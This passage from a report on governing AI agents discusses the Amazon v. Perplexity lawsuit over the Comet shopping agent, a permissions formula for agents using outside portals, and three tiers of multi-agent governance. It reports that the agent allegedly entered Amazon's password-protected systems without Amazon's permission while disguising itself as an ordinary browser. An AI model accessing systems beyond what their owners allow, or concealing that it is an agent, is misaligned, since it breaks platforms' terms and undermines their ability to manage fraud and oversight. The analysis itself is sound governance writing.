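A company's own approval is not enough for its agent to act on another firm's system, even if every department and regulator is satisfied. The US case that addresses this most directly concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet includes an agent that can shop for users in their Amazon accounts if they allow it. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, and sued in November 2025, arguing that the agent entered its systems without permission and disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user has the same rights as the user, and that Amazon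 wanted to stop customers from choosing their own assistant.

In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity's agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. The judge found it likely that Perplexity had broken federal and state laws against unauthorised computer access, because its agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. A federal appeals court suspended the injunction later that month, which let the agent continue for the time being.

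A preliminary injunction rests on what a court thinks is likely and does not finally decide the case, but the reasoning has a precedent. In 2016 the same appeals court held that the company Power Ventures broke the law when it kept using Facebook accounts with their owners' consent after Facebook had told it to stop. The court later took a more lenient view of collecting data from web pages that don't require a login, which may be why the injunction was limited to password-protected areas.

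Perplexity's argument has some force. A customer may ask a relative to place an order, and an agent could do the same for someone who cannot easily use a website. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant and sells advertising aimed at human shoppers, so it has a commercial reason to keep other companies' agents out. But a platform also has to deal with fraud and mistaken orders, which is harder when it cannot tell agents from people, so it remains unclear who should decide.

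Suppose the forklift firm puts its invoices on a customer portal, and the manufacturer wants its agent to collect them with a finance clerk's login. The company had limited the agent to A ∩ U ∩ T, the permissions that the company has given the agent, that the user also has, and that the task needs. A fourth set now belongs in the formula:

A ∩ U ∩ T ∩ X

where X contains what the portal's owner allows an automated visitor to do. The clerk may download invoices, so the first three sets all include that permission. If the portal's terms forbid agents, X does not, and the agent must leave the download to the clerk. The manufacturer's one-page authorisation record should therefore also list each outside system, the terms under which the agent may use it, and someone who checks whether those terms have changed.

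Banks also face this problem when outside agents use their systems. The OCC's framework covers agents that interact through a bank's own channels, such as a customer's assistant that logs in to pay a bill. A bank may want its agent to enter other firms' portals while keeping unknown agents out of its own portals.

### One organisation, a shared framework or neither

Reid and colleagues sort such situations into three tiers by the least common governance that binds the agents. Their work concerns agents that interact with one another, but the tiers also suit a single agent on someone else's platform.

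| Tier | Example | What trust rests on | Who can impose controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The payments agent asks another of the manufacturer's agents for a contract | The company knows where both agents came from | The manufacturer |
| Federated governance | The agent orders parts from suppliers' agents on a marketplace with agreed rules | The marketplace or agreement vouches for its members | The manufacturer for its own agent, and whoever runs the shared framework |
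| Open environment | An unknown agent emails the manufacturer an offer | Checks on each exchange, or nothing | The manufacturer for its own agent, and others only through voluntary standards |

Each tier adds risks to those of the tier before. Within one company, errors can spread between agents with the same owner. In a shared framework, participants also have competing interests and cannot see inside one another's systems. In an open environment, the company may not know who is responsible for the other agent. At the manufacturer, the three department heads can test every part of the first example before they sign. In the second, they depend on the marketplace to remove a supplier whose agent misbehaves, and in the third, they can only limit what their own agent accepts and does.

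Companies seem to be cautious about moving beyond the first tier. Reid and colleagues consulted industry representatives in mid-2026 and found that public-facing agents mostly had narrow tasks, such as extracting data from documents or answering questions from a handbook. They covered only a selection of companies and describe the result as a snapshot of a fast-moving market.

Reid and colleagues argue that an organisation enters the second or third tier by choosing to operate there, whatever its technology can do. The manufacturer has that choice, since a clerk can download the invoices instead. A bank with a public website has less choice. They also report that consumers' agents, such as OpenClaw, are starting to use companies' customer services. The people who run these agents need no approval from a risk department, so a bank can end up dealing with unknown agents without having decided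 to.

The tiers also help less when the parties disagree about who sets the rules. Amazon regarded its store as a place with one owner and binding terms, while Perplexity thought the customer's permission was enough. Reid and colleagues explicitly leave out cases in which a person or company does not follow agreed governance. Even the first tier describes only who controls the agents, not who regulates the business. A bank that owns every agent and every system they use may still have to satisfy all five sets of rules.
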